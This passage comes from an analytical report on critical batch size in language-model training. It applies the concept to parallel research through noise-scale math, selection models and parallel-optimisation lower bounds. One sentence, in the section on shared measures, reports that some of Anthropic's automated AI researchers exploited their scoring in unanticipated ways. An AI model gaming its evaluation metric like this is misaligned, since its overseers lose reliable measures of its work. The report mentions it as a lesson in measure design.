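The batch size at which the limit appeared was far less consistent. Momentum allowed much larger batches than plain gradient steps. Some kinds of network could use much larger batches than others, but wider networks did not always have a higher limit than narrow ones. The dataset usually mattered less than the model or the algorithm, and its size had no consistent effect. Popular shortcuts, such as raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, failed on some problems and at some batch sizes.

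Shallue and colleagues also examined whether large batches produce models that do worse on new data. They found no evidence of this, and attributed many of the disagreements in earlier papers to differences in how thoroughly each team tuned its large-batch runs and how long it trained them. They measured training in steps rather than hours, so their results apply to training time only if a step takes about as long with a large batch as with a small one. They considered this realistic on some hardware, over a range of batch sizes.

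### Longer training, larger batches

Language models have since grown so much that their size seemed like it might set the critical batch size. Developers usually increase model size and the amount of data together, so their effects are hard to separate. Zhang and colleagues separated them by training models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights to fixed targets.

They define the critical batch size as the one that requires 20 per cent more data than perfect scaling would. The table gives their results for models trained on about 20 tokens per weight. The last column uses the definition from the previous section, fitted E_min divided by fitted S_min. Batch sizes are in sequences of 512 tokens.

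| Weights | Training tokens | Minimum steps (fitted) | Critical batch size, 20% overhead | Critical batch size, E_min/S_min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 1,294 | 745 | 2,190 |
| 151 million | 3.1 billion | 1,752 | 955 | 3,240 |
| 302 million | 6.1 billion | 2,095 | 1,390 | 5,430 |
| 604 million | 12.3 billion | 2,460 | 1,890 | 7,910 |
| 1.2 billion | 24.6 billion | 3,897 | 2,530 | 11,130 |

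The same runs thus give critical batch sizes that differ by a factor of three or four, depending on the definition.

When Zhang and colleagues held the data at 3.1 billion tokens and increased only the number of weights, the critical batch size hardly changed. In their fit, it is proportional to the number of weights to the power 0.087, so a model eight times larger can use batches about 20 per cent larger. Increasing the data had a much stronger effect, with an exponent of 0.47, so eight times as much data allows batches about 2.7 times larger.

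This seems to contradict Shallue and colleagues, who saw no consistent effect of dataset size, but the two groups varied different things. Zhang and colleagues used more data by training for longer, which reached a lower loss. Shallue and colleagues varied the size of the collection from which they drew examples while training to a given target. The noise scale depends on how much the examples' gradients differ at the model's current weights, and there is no obvious reason why a larger collection would change that.

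Zhang and colleagues support their finding with two theoretical arguments. The first is that beyond a certain width, networks that follow suitable scaling rules all train in nearly the same way, so making them wider should not change the critical batch size. The second uses a simple linear model to study the effect of more data. If noise causes most of the remaining error, the critical batch size grows as a power of the amount of data. If most of the error remains because the weights have not yet moved far enough, the critical batch size is one, and the best use of the data is to take as many steps as possible.

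More recent measurements mostly agree that model size has little effect on the limit. Merrill and colleagues saw similar limits for their two models. *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026), on models that handle three kinds of data, reports no effect of model size at 13 billion tokens, and a limit that grows more slowly than the amount of training data. Developers already use the formula of Zhang and colleagues to choose batch sizes. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes runs of 1 to 152 billion tokens with batch sizes set 20 per cent below the formula's value as a safety margin.

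Training on more data therefore leaves more room for parallel work, but it still takes longer. With a hundred times as much data, the formula allows batches about nine times larger, so training still needs more than eleven times as many steps. The fitted minimum likewise triples from the top of the table to the bottom. Adding chips therefore cannot keep the training time constant as the data grows, unless the steps themselves get faster.

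### Growing the batch during a run

Merrill and colleagues found that the critical batch size of the OLMo models started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. "Near zero" here means small compared with 4,096 documents, since the smallest batch they tried at the start was 64 documents. The critical batch size also rose in the 2018 experiments, typically tenfold or more over a run.

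In this comparison, the noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude for both models. It rose in a similar way to the critical batch size for the smaller model, but not for the larger one. Merrill and colleagues conclude that it is not a reliable substitute for the critical batch size. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* calls it a useful intuition for where returns start to diminish, but "not an exact critical-batch estimator".

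Merrill and colleagues used these measurements to plan when to enlarge the batch, and tested the plan by training OLMo 1B from scratch on 608 billion tokens, then on a final 50 billion while the learning rate fell to zero. They started with 1,024 documents per batch and doubled the batch size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. This took 43 per cent fewer steps than a run that stayed at 1,024 throughout. A third run, which used 4,096 from the start, took 75 per cent fewer steps than the 1,024 run.

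| Run | Steps saved | Final training loss | Error on answers to test questions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 0% | 2.5486 | 0.9999 |
| Growing from 1,024 to 4,096 | 43% | 2.5433 | 1.0076 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5506 | 1.0193 |

The evidence that the growing batch succeeded is weaker than Merrill and colleagues suggest. The growing batch had the lowest training loss, but the small batch did best on the test questions, and on two other collections of text the growing batch won one comparison and lost one at the end of training. Using large batches from the start raised the final training loss by only 0.002, and before the final phase the large-batch run was ahead of the small-batch one. All these gaps in final training loss are smaller than the 0.01 that Merrill and colleagues ignore when they measure the limit. A laboratory in a hurry might reasonably have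 chosen the large-batch run for its 75 per cent saving.

The levelling off is also hard to reconcile with the power law of Zhang and colleagues. If the limit stays at 4,096 documents for the rest of a run, its average over the run can never exceed that number, so the power law would have to flatten for very long runs. Merrill and colleagues say only that it is unclear whether their curve would reproduce the law.

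Zhou and colleagues trained larger models, raising the batch size from 2 million tokens to 4, 5 and then 6 million at intervals of 125 billion tokens. Training loss and scores on two exam-style tests were better than with a constant batch of 4 million. However, over 500 billion tokens their schedule takes about 12 per cent more steps than the constant batch, which could account for some of the gain. The advantage nearly vanished when they weakened weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Raising the learning rate along with the batch, as Merrill and colleagues did, brought no improvement.

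### Is there one critical size?

Zhou and colleagues argue that the critical batch size doesn't apply to the way developers now train language models. Many developers warm up the learning rate briefly, hold it constant for most of the run and lower it only at the end. In their experiments, small batches came to need more data than large ones during the constant phase. They therefore replace the critical batch size with two quantities: the smallest batch that can reach a given loss, and the batch that reaches it with the least data. Both grow as the target loss gets lower.

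Their fits cover five models and thirteen batch sizes but use a single learning rate, which they list as a limitation and which may well explain the reversal. If so, the results show what happens when people don't adjust the learning rate to the batch size, which is fairly common in practice, and don't refute a theory that assumes this adjustment.

Other work does support the idea of a best batch size, though. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a formula for the loss in terms of batch size and number of steps. In this formula, returns diminish at large batch sizes, but the best batch size can be well above one, whereas some earlier formulas imply that a batch of one always makes the best use of data. Zhang and colleagues likewise measured overhead starting from a batch of 256 and found very small batches difficult to train well. The standard curve may therefore overstate how efficiently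 batches below some size use data, but diminishing returns at large sizes are not in dispute.

The measured critical batch size also depends on the test used to find it. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* describes runs on 10.4 billion tokens with batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The best losses at these batch sizes differed by at most 0.004, so the paper places all of them below the critical size. For a run of that length, the formula of Zhang and colleagues would put the limit at roughly 0.9 million tokens. The two studies used different training methods. They also used different tests, since the first measures how much worse the model gets on a fixed amount of data, while Zhang and colleagues measure how much more data it takes to reach the same loss. Late in training, when the loss falls very slowly, a tiny difference in loss can correspond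 to a lot of data.

The critical batch size can depend just as much on the measure of success. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) studies models that learn from records of user actions, and fits the 2018 curve to several measures from the same runs. The critical batch size was about 570 for the loss and for how often the right item appeared among the model's top ten suggestions. It was about a third of that for measures that give more credit when the right item is near the very top.

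A critical number of experiments would likewise depend on the research goal. A team that wants any battery lasting ten years and a team that wants the best possible battery could run identical experiments but reach their limits at different numbers. The limit would also depend on how the team works. In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues measured a limit of 15,000 images on ImageNet, while other groups were already training well with batches of up to 64,000, some with more refined methods. Similarly, a laboratory that gains nothing beyond 100 experiments per round may have found the limit of its current way of using results.

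The critical batch size is lowest at the start of training, so an early measurement would badly understate how many examples the model can use at once later. For the same reason, a young research field might look saturated with a handful of experiments. Critical batch sizes range from tens of examples to millions, so a number measured in one field is a poor guide to another. The general shape of the curve has held up much better across tasks than any particular value, so it more plausibly applies to research.

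## Translating the formula to research that averages its experiments

The trade-off between steps and examples applies to a research team only if each quantity in it has a counterpart in the team's work. No published source seems to set out these counterparts, so those in the table are a proposal.

| In training | In research | When the match is close |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The current design, or what the team currently believes | The design is a list of settings that the team can change a little at a time |
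| Loss | An agreed measure of how good the design is | Everyone uses the same measure |
| Example | One experiment | The experiment gives information about every setting |
| Gradient noise | The spread in what single experiments suggest | The errors are independent |
| Averaging gradients | Pooling the evidence | Poor results count as well as good ones |
| Learning rate | How far the team changes the design after one round | The team can make half a change when the evidence is weak |
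| Step | Round | The team waits for all the results before it plans again |
| Minimum steps | Rounds needed if each round gave perfect information | The goal stays the same |
| Critical batch size | Critical number of experiments, N_crit | All of the above |

The analogy is weakest in matching an example to an experiment. Each example gives a network one slope per weight, so a network with a billion weights gets a billion slopes. An experiment often gives a single number, such as a test score, and the team has to work out which of its changes caused the result. McCandlish and colleagues expected the number of weights to have little effect on the noise scale, but the number of settings matters a great deal when each experiment gives only one number.

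The analogy also fails when the team is working on a theory instead of a design, because there is no obvious way to move a tenth of the way from one theory to another, or to average two of them.

### An old joke and some newer relatives

Machine-learning researchers have joked about "graduate student descent" since at least 2011. Wiktionary defines it as choosing a model's settings by hand and without a system, as graduate students often have to, and attributes the phrase to the computer scientist David McAllester. The student changes a setting, looks at the result and decides what to change next, much as gradient descent adjusts a model's weights step by step.

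Mark Saroufim extended the joke to parallel work. In a passage quoted in Changelog's *Machine Learning*, he calls graduate student descent "fully parallelizable" over all of a laboratory's students or employees. Taken literally, that would mean there is no critical number of experiments.

The 2026 essay *what if we make research compute-bound?* makes a more serious comparison, likening science to a computer that spends more time moving data than calculating. It argues that science is slow because papers leave out failed experiments and much of what researchers know, so every new laboratory has to rediscover what was left out. It suggests that AI agents with good shared records could turn extra computing power into progress much more directly. The bottleneck it describes is the flow of information between researchers, whereas a critical batch size exists even when every result reaches everyone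 instantly.

The closest mathematical work is *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026), which treats a team of AI agents as an optimisation method. Each agent is given one part of a shared solution to improve, and a coordinator decides which improvements to accept. The paper proves how quickly such a team approaches the best solution under certain assumptions. However, its limit on parallel work comes from changes that interfere with each other, not from noise that averaging removes.

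### Repeating one experiment

Trammell points out that repeating the same research is mostly worthless, because a second copy of a blueprint adds nothing to the first. Repeating noisy measurements is an exception, and the training formula applies to it almost unchanged.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new training method raises a model's test score. Each run uses a different random seed, so the score varies even when nothing else changes. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, and the new method raises the average score by 2 points. If the team trains one model with each method, the difference between their scores has a variance of 4 + 4 = 8. The square of the true difference is 4, so the noise scale is 8/4, or two pairs of runs.

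With n independent pairs, the variance of the average difference is 8/n. A standard sample-size rule calls for about eight times the noise scale, or 16 pairs here, to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. McCandlish and colleagues note that basic statistical methods for choosing a sample size implicitly use the noise scale.

If the team adopts whichever method scores higher on average, it chooses correctly 76 per cent of the time after one pair, 84 per cent after two and 98 per cent after eight. Eight more pairs could add at most 2 percentage points. Returns diminish as they do in training, but the curve has a different shape because the training formula assumes that a team makes a smaller change when its evidence is weak, which a yes-or-no decision doesn't allow.

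With a thousand pairs, the team would know the difference to within about 0.1 points, but it would have answered only one question. This is like taking one training step with a perfect gradient. Even with a perfect answer, the team would not know which method to try next.

### Probing many choices at once

Most teams have many settings to choose, and they can test all of them at once. An evolution strategy is an optimisation method that does this by trying variations of the design, each with random changes to all the settings. It measures how much each variation changes the score, then combines the results into a single change that moves the design towards the variations that raised the score and away from those that lowered it.

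Evolution strategies are named after natural selection. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) uses the same general law to describe natural selection and gradient descent with random batches. In both an evolution strategy and ordinary training, each update uses the true gradient plus sampling noise.

Suppose a design has two settings. Raising the first by one unit would add 3 points to the score, and raising the second by one unit would add 4, but the team doesn't know this. One researcher raises both settings by one unit, and the score rises by 7. The method credits each setting with 7 points per unit, which is far too much. Another researcher raises the first setting by one unit and lowers the second by one unit, and the score falls by 1. The method credits the first setting with −1 and the second with +1, because the second was lowered.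 Averaging the two researchers' estimates for each setting gives 3 and 4, which are the true effects.

Each estimate was wrong because it included the effect of the other setting. In this pair of experiments, those errors happened to cancel completely. When the changes are random, the errors cancel only gradually over many experiments, so the estimates are noisy even if every measurement is perfect.

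The size of this noise follows from standard facts about the normal distribution. Interpreting the result as a number of experiments is new to this report.

Let d be the number of settings and G the list of their true slopes. For each probe, or test variation, the team draws one random number per setting from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. These numbers form a list u, and the team changes the settings by δu, where δ is small. If the effects of the changes add up and the measurement is exact, the score changes by δGᵀu. Dividing by δ and multiplying by u gives the probe's estimate of the slopes:

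g = (Gᵀu)u

Averaged over many probes, g equals G, because the false credit from other settings cancels out. The noise scale also requires the average squared length of g. Gaussian probes have no preferred direction, so the calculation can use axes on which G points along the first one. Then Gᵀu is |G|u₁, and

average of |g|² = |G|² × average of u₁²(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²) = |G|²(3 + (d − 1)) = |G|²(d + 2)

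The 3 is the average fourth power of a standard normal variable, and each of the other d − 1 products averages 1. Subtracting |G|² leaves a total variance of (d + 1)|G|². Dividing that by |G|² gives the simple noise scale:

B_simple = d + 1

For 50 settings, it is 51. This assumes that the team knows the score of the unchanged design and subtracts it from every measurement. Otherwise each estimate would also include the starting score multiplied by random numbers, which could easily be much larger than the slopes.

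Real measurements also have errors. If each score has an independent error with variance σ², dividing by δ and multiplying by u adds dσ²/δ² to the total variance. The noise scale becomes

B_simple = d + 1 + dσ²/(δ²|G|²)

A typical probe changes the score by δ|G|. If the typical measurement error is equally large, the last term equals d, and the noise scale for 50 settings is 101.

When the curvature is the same for every setting, the simple and full noise scales agree, and N_crit is 51 with exact measurements. Suppose such a team would need ten rounds if it knew the exact slopes in each one. The curve from training then gives:

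| Probes per round | Rounds | Total experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 112 | 560 |
| 51 | 20 | 1,020 |
| 510 | 11 | 5,610 |

With exact measurements, the noise scale stays at 51 as the design improves, because the false credit shrinks along with the slopes. Measurement errors don't shrink, so in the noisy case, halving all the slopes raises the last term from 50 to 200 and the noise scale from 101 to 251. A team close to the best design could therefore use more experiments at once, just as a network can use larger batches late in training. Larger changes to the settings would make their effects easier to measure but less likely to add up.

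If some settings are much more sensitive than others, N_crit can be far from d + 1. For exact measurements, the full noise scale is

B_noise = 1 + |G|² tr(H)/(GᵀHG)

Suppose one of the 50 settings has 100 times the curvature of the others. If all the remaining improvement lies in an ordinary setting, the noise scale is 150, because random credit to the sensitive setting does so much harm. If all of it lies in the sensitive setting, the noise scale is only about 2.5. So counting the settings is a poor way to estimate N_crit for a real project.

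### Choosing the experiments instead of drawing them at random

Researchers can plan their probes, whereas training usually draws its examples at random. If measurements are exact, the simplest plan is to test the unchanged design and then change one setting at a time. For 50 settings, this takes 51 runs and gives every slope exactly. An evolution strategy with 51 random probes makes only half as much progress in the round.

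Measurement noise can reverse that advantage. The next table assumes 50 settings with equal curvature, a known score for the unchanged design, and noise as large as the typical effect of a random probe. It shows progress as a percentage of what exact slopes would allow.

| Plan | Runs | Progress without noise | Progress with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to all settings | 50 | 50% | 33% |
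| One setting at a time | 50 | 100% | 2% |
| Balanced changes to all settings | 52 | 100% | 51% |

In the balanced plan, each run moves every setting up or down by the same amount, in a pattern that makes the false credit cancel exactly, as in the example with two settings. Every run then gives information about all 50 settings.

Changing one setting at a time works poorly when there is noise, because each change typically has about a seventh of the effect of a random probe. If the team could safely make each change seven times larger, progress would rise to about 50 per cent, almost the same as with the balanced plan. The better plan therefore depends on how far the team can move each setting before the slopes change.

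Planning also lowers N_crit. In the noisy case, the noise scale is 101 for random probes and 50 for balanced ones. A team that plans well learns more from each experiment, so it reaches the limit with fewer of them. A low N_crit can therefore be a sign of efficient research.

### When pooling works

These calculations require small changes whose effects add up, a shared measure of success and results that the team can combine.

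Changes that each help on their own can fail when combined. In the taxi example, w starts at 1, the loss is 12.5, and a step size of 0.1 moves w to 2. Suppose one researcher doubles the step size and another independently finds a way to double every gradient. Either change alone takes w to 3, the best value, and lowers the loss to 2.5. Together they take w to 5, where the loss is 12.5, the same as at the start.

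Ilin and Richtárik give an exact condition for avoiding this. They write the overall loss as a sum of terms, and if no term depends on more than one of the changed parts, the separate improvements add exactly, even when the changes are large. Their coordinator sorts the parts into groups that meet this condition, tests every proposed change, and accepts the group with the largest total improvement. With three groups, for example, the accepted group provides at least a third of the sum of the separate improvements. If every part affects every other, the coordinator can safely accept only one change per round, unless it also tests combinations.

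They tried this with AI agents planning routes for robots that must not collide. On the larger task, the median search was about twice as fast with a team of six agents as with a single agent. Letting the coordinator accept the best combination it had tested cut the team's search time by about another 30 per cent. Most of the potential sixfold gain was still missing, but the comparison can't show how much of the shortfall came from interference. It does suggest that a team may reach its limit because it can't adopt all its good ideas together, a problem that repeating experiments more times would not solve.

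A shared measure can be hard to find too. Anthropic ran nine automated AI researchers in parallel on an AI alignment problem, each starting from a different research direction, and scored them all on the same measure. Some of them exploited the scoring in ways the company hadn't anticipated. It now sees designing good measures as the main bottleneck for this kind of research. Averaging doesn't fix a faulty measure, since a larger round only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

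A team must also be able to combine its results. It can average two suggested learning rates, but it usually can't average two network architectures.

Repeating a training run with different seeds meets all these conditions. Every run is scored the same way, the team can average the results, and there is only one change to evaluate. Amplify Partners' *the ai research experimentation problem* quotes a paper abstract on how hard it is to interpret results that vary so much between runs in deep reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error. McCandlish and colleagues had the same problem in their 2018 batch-size experiments. They report that their curves for some Atari games, such as Pong, are noisy because they didn't average over several seeds.

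A hyperparameter sweep, in which a team trains a model with many different settings, meets the conditions only in part. In *AgentJet* (2026), an AI agent had to find the smallest batch size that would still train a language model well on competition mathematics, and whether that size depended on the limit on response length. The agent planned three rounds, and tried batch sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the first. By the third, it had found that 16 was the smallest size that worked well at the original response limit, and that 32 and 64 were no better. It then ran seven jobs in parallel with shorter and longer limits, and found that response length mattered more than batch size.

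Every run in the sweep contributed to the conclusion, including those that trained badly. But the agent was testing whether the effects of two settings are additive, which the evolution-strategy calculation assumes. It also needed the earlier results to decide which batch sizes to test again.

Running many independent attempts and keeping the best one violates the conditions entirely. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), agents work separately on the same task, and only the highest score counts. An extra attempt can raise that score but never lower it, whereas a poor result would lower an average.

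## Research that picks the best experiment

The derivation of the critical batch size relies on averaging, so its curve may not apply to a team that tries many ideas and keeps only the best. Selection may also have limits, and three simple models give different answers about them, depending on how the gains are distributed and whether one success must come before the next. The models' numbers are new calculations from standard formulas, not published findings.

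### Keeping the best of many ideas

Suppose each idea changes a design's score by a random amount, normally distributed around zero, and the team adopts the best idea in each round. The expected gain is 1.54 standard deviations with 10 ideas, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000.

Returns diminish from the start. Doubling the number of ideas raises the expected gain by 21 per cent at 10 ideas, 10 per cent at 100 and 6 per cent at 1,000. There is no critical number at which adding ideas goes from useful to useless. The gain has no ceiling either, but doubling the gain from a round of 100 ideas takes about two million ideas.

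Splitting the same number of experiments into several rounds produces much more progress if each round builds on the last winner, the gains add up and good ideas don't become rarer. Under these assumptions, a thousand experiments gain 3.24 standard deviations in one round, 25 in ten rounds of 100 and 154 in a hundred rounds of 10. A team with time for only ten rounds would gain 15 standard deviations with 10 experiments per round and 32 with 1,000, which is about twice as much progress for a hundred times as many experiments.

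If good ideas become rarer, long chains of rounds lose much of their advantage. Suppose the spread of the gains shrinks by 10 per cent after every round. Ten rounds of 100 experiments then gain 16.3, while a hundred rounds of 10 gain 15.4, because the later rounds add almost nothing.

The shape of the distribution matters just as much. Very large gains almost never happen under a normal distribution, but in some fields most ideas may add a little and a few may add a great deal. A Pareto distribution describes this case. The chance that a gain exceeds x falls as 1/x^α, so a smaller α means more very large gains. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) proves that, for any α above 1, the expected largest gain among n ideas grows as n^(1/α) for large n. The table uses α = 3 and a smallest gain of 1, so one idea in a thousand gains more than 10. Its last column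 covers the opposite case, where gains have a ceiling and are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The units differ between columns.

| How the team uses 1,000 experiments | Normal gains | Heavy-tailed gains | Gains between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of 1,000 | 3.24 | 13.5 | 1.0 |
| Ten rounds of 100 | 25.1 | 62.9 | 9.9 |
| A hundred rounds of 10 | 154 | 295 | 91 |

A hundred small rounds gain 47 times as much as one large round when gains are normally distributed, 22 times as much when they are heavy-tailed, and 91 times as much when they have a ceiling. With even heavier tails, splitting the experiments into rounds helps much less. If the tail exponent α is 1.25, for example, a round with ten times as many experiments gains about 6.3 times as much.

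The last column follows the training curve exactly. The expected best of n such gains is n/(n + 1), which equals 1/(1 + 1/n). In training, a step with batch size n makes the same share of the best possible progress when the noise scale is 1. N_crit is therefore 1, even though the team picks the best result instead of averaging. The limit here comes from the ceiling on gains, since two ideas get two thirds of the way there on average.

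All these figures assume that the team can recognise the best idea. If the test's errors are as large as the real differences between ideas, the top-scoring idea out of 1,000 appears to gain 4.58 standard deviations on average but really gains only 2.29. Repeating some tests and averaging the results then becomes useful again. With 100 test runs, testing 50 ideas twice each gains 1.84 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.77 for testing 100 ideas once.

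A faulty measure can do more damage as the search widens. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) applies the Pareto calculation to tweaks that raise a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for real quality. The typical gain from the best of K tweaks again grows as K^(1/α), so a team that searches widely could find a tweak that greatly raises the score without improving quality.

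### Breakthroughs that have to come in order

Some ideas either work or fail, and some successes are possible only after others. Suppose a project needs S_min breakthroughs in a fixed order. Each attempt at the current one succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, and the team makes n attempts per round. The round fails only if all n attempts fail, so the expected number of rounds is

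S_min / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

For p = 0.01, each breakthrough takes:

| Attempts per round | Chance that a round succeeds | Expected rounds | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.5 | 105 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.58 | 158 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 1.00 | 1,000 |

There is again a critical number of attempts per round, close to 1/p. The first tenfold increase in attempts per round saves nearly 90 rounds with few extra attempts in total, while the last saves about half a round and uses more than 800 extra attempts. The trade-off curve bends more sharply than in training. The team needs twice the minimum number of rounds at 69 attempts per round, but twice the minimum number of attempts only at about 160, whereas in training both happen at the critical batch size. Past that range, the number of rounds still to be saved falls exponentially, while the excess steps in training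 shrink only as 1/B.

The limit comes from redundant successes, not from noise. A thousand attempts produce about ten successes, and nine of them are unnecessary because all ten solve the same problem. The limit would move or disappear if the team could use all ten, or start on the next breakthrough before finishing this one.

In this model, N_crit rises as problems get harder. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a breakthrough, about 10,000 attempts can usefully run at once. A project that alternates between easy and hard breakthroughs would waste most of the attempts it made at the easy ones if it kept every round the same size.

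Better judgement about what to try has the opposite effect. If it raises p from 1 to 10 per cent, a team making 10 attempts per round needs 1.5 rounds per breakthrough instead of 10.5. A team making 1,000 attempts per round gains almost nothing, because it already succeeded in almost every round. Good judgement and large rounds can therefore partly substitute for each other.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) model a similar choice in economic terms. An innovator ranks candidates, such as drug molecules, by their predicted chance of success and pays for each test. Testing in parallel is faster, but testing one by one lets the innovator stop at the first success. One-by-one testing is more profitable if delay costs nothing, but if delay is costly, parallel testing becomes more profitable once each test takes longer than some threshold.

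Faster tests help sequential testing more than parallel testing, so Agrawal and colleagues expect laboratories to settle into either slow parallel testing or fast sequential testing. They think AI predictions could push science towards fast sequential testing, but that this shift might require public investment in faster tests. This fits the breakthrough model, in which a team gains more from shorter rounds than from larger ones once 1/p is small.

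*Parallel Black-Box Complexity with Tail Bounds* (2019) proves a theorem that comes close to the model. It analyses search methods that improve a string of zeros and ones. In LeadingOnes, one of its test problems, the score is the number of ones before the first zero, so a method has to correct the digits in order. A trial that changes one random digit of a string of length L picks the needed digit with probability 1/L. The theorem gives a minimum number of rounds, which falls in inverse proportion to the number of parallel trials until that number reaches about L, which is 1/p. After that, the minimum falls only logarithmically, because lucky trials can correct several digits at once. The theorem covers methods that build each new string from a single earlier one. Limits for methods that combine several strings are an open problem.

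### Narrowing down a search

Suppose one of the last million code changes to a program broke it. The team can test the program as it stood after any change, and the result shows whether the fault came before or after that point. With 1 test per round, the team halves the range each time and finds the faulty change in 20 rounds. With 9 tests per round, it cuts the range into 10 parts each time and needs 6 rounds. With 99 tests per round it needs 3 rounds, and with 999 it needs 2.

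If each round has n tests, it cuts the range into n + 1 parts, and the number of rounds is log(1,000,000)/log(n + 1), rounded up. Halving the number of rounds requires roughly squaring the number of tests per round. The two-round search uses 1,998 tests in total, the three-round search 297 and the slowest search 20. There is no critical number of tests per round, because very large rounds keep saving time until 999,999 tests finish the search in one round. But the number of extra tests needed to save each round rises steeply from the start.

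The code search is fast because the changes have an order, so each answer rules out everything on one side of a point. *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) studies functions with limited slope that may have some hills, and counts the rounds needed to find a point where a smoothed version of the function is almost flat. It proves that on a line, the best possible number of rounds is, up to constant factors, the logarithm of the problem's range divided by log(P + 1), where P is the number of queries per round. This is the same law as for the code search. It also proves that in a space with enough dimensions, where points have no such order, parallel queries reduce the number of rounds by at most a constant factor, provided P is at most some fixed power of the number of dimensions.

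### Why parallel queries can fail in many dimensions

Liu's second result belongs to a line of work that goes back to Arkadi Nemirovski in 1994. These theorems describe an idealised team looking for the lowest point of an unknown function of d variables. In each round the team can choose many points, but it must choose them all before it learns the function's exact value and slope at any of them. Most of the theorems are about convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no false low points.

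Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, take convex functions whose slope is at most G, over a box whose opposite corners are a distance D apart. The team may ask any number of questions per round up to a fixed power of d. For every method that uses r rounds, there is a function on which the method's answer is too high by at least

GD × [1/(2√(r + 1)) − (r + ½) log d/√d]

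When r is much smaller than the cube root of d, the second term hardly matters, and the error shrinks no faster than 1/√r. Ordinary methods reach that rate with one question per round, so extra questions improve the error by at most a constant factor. Balkanski and Singer find a similar limit for functions that curve upwards at a guaranteed rate, where the error shrinks as 1/r. When they wrote the paper, they didn't know that Nemirovski had used almost the same construction for a different way of measuring distance, so they describe their contribution as limited.

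The proof uses a function with a list of hidden directions. For each direction, take how far a point lies along it and subtract a small penalty that grows down the list. The function's value at that point is the largest of these numbers, and its slope reveals only the direction that produced it. In a space with many dimensions, any guess is almost perpendicular to a direction the team doesn't know yet. In a million dimensions, the chance that a random guess lines up with a given direction by even 1 per cent is less than one in 10²². The undiscovered directions therefore contribute almost nothing, and the only one a query can reveal is the next on the list, because it has the smallest penalty among them. All the queries in a round together reveal at most that one new direction, and the team needs every direction to get close to the lowest point.

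A machine in which each fault hides the next behaves much the same way. A thousand simultaneous tests all find the first fault, and nobody can find the second until someone repairs the first. This is the breakthrough model with a critical number of about one.

*Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (Diakonikolas and Guzmán, 2018) extends the result to smooth functions and to many other ways of measuring distance. In most of these cases, when d is large enough for the required accuracy, parallel queries reduce the number of rounds by at most a factor of about log d. Exceeding this limit requires a number of queries exponential in d. With that many queries, a team could test every point on a fine grid over the whole region and keep the best one, but with 50 settings and ten values for each, the grid would have 10⁵⁰ points. The lower bounds in *Bias-Reduced and Parallel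 Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Convex Optimization in $\ell_p$ Geometries* (2026) have the same exception.

These limits apply even without noise. Diakonikolas and Guzmán note that when measurements are noisy, averaging parallel queries can still reduce the statistical part of the error at the usual rate. Similarly, in the training formula, larger batches remove the steps that noise adds but leave S_min.

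Large rounds do help when the answer must be very precise. *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) shows that for convex functions of limited slope on a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, gradient descent is as good as any parallel method up to about √d rounds. Among methods without parallel queries, it stays the best up to about d rounds. When the target takes more than √d rounds, parallel methods can do better, and the paper's method reaches an error of ε in about d^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) rounds. *Closing the Computational-Query Depth Gap in Parallel Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) reports that nobody had yet improved on that number of rounds.

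The parallel method saves rounds but uses many more queries. With constants and logarithms ignored, gradient descent needs about a million rounds of one query each to reach an error of 0.001 in a million dimensions. The parallel method needs about 10,000 rounds but a trillion queries per round, or 10¹⁶ in total. Bubeck and colleagues leave open whether a method with equally few rounds could use fewer queries.

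The theorems have two large gaps when applied to research. They concern the worst case, a function built to reveal as little as possible, and experiments on an ordinary research problem may reveal far more. They also require an enormous number of dimensions, so they don't apply to a team tuning 50 settings. With a million queries per round and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the conditions of Bubeck and colleagues cover only about seven rounds in a million dimensions and about 1,700 in a trillion. The theorems still establish that abundant parallel experiments cannot, in general, replace successive rounds, even with perfect measurements and unlimited time to think between rounds.

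### When a few rounds are enough

Clinical trials are close to the opposite extreme. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) studies a trial with two treatments and T patients. Doctors treat the patients in M batches and can change their choice of treatment only between batches. The results for each treatment vary randomly around an unknown average, with a variance of at most about 1. The aim is to keep regret low, where regret is the total benefit lost because some patients receive the worse treatment.

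If the doctors could learn from every patient before treating the next, the worst-case regret would grow as √T. The table shows how close regret gets to that rate with a few batches, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Batches | Growth of worst-case regret | With a million patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 2,700 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 1,600 |
| 5 | T^(16/31) | 1,250 |
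| One per patient | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |

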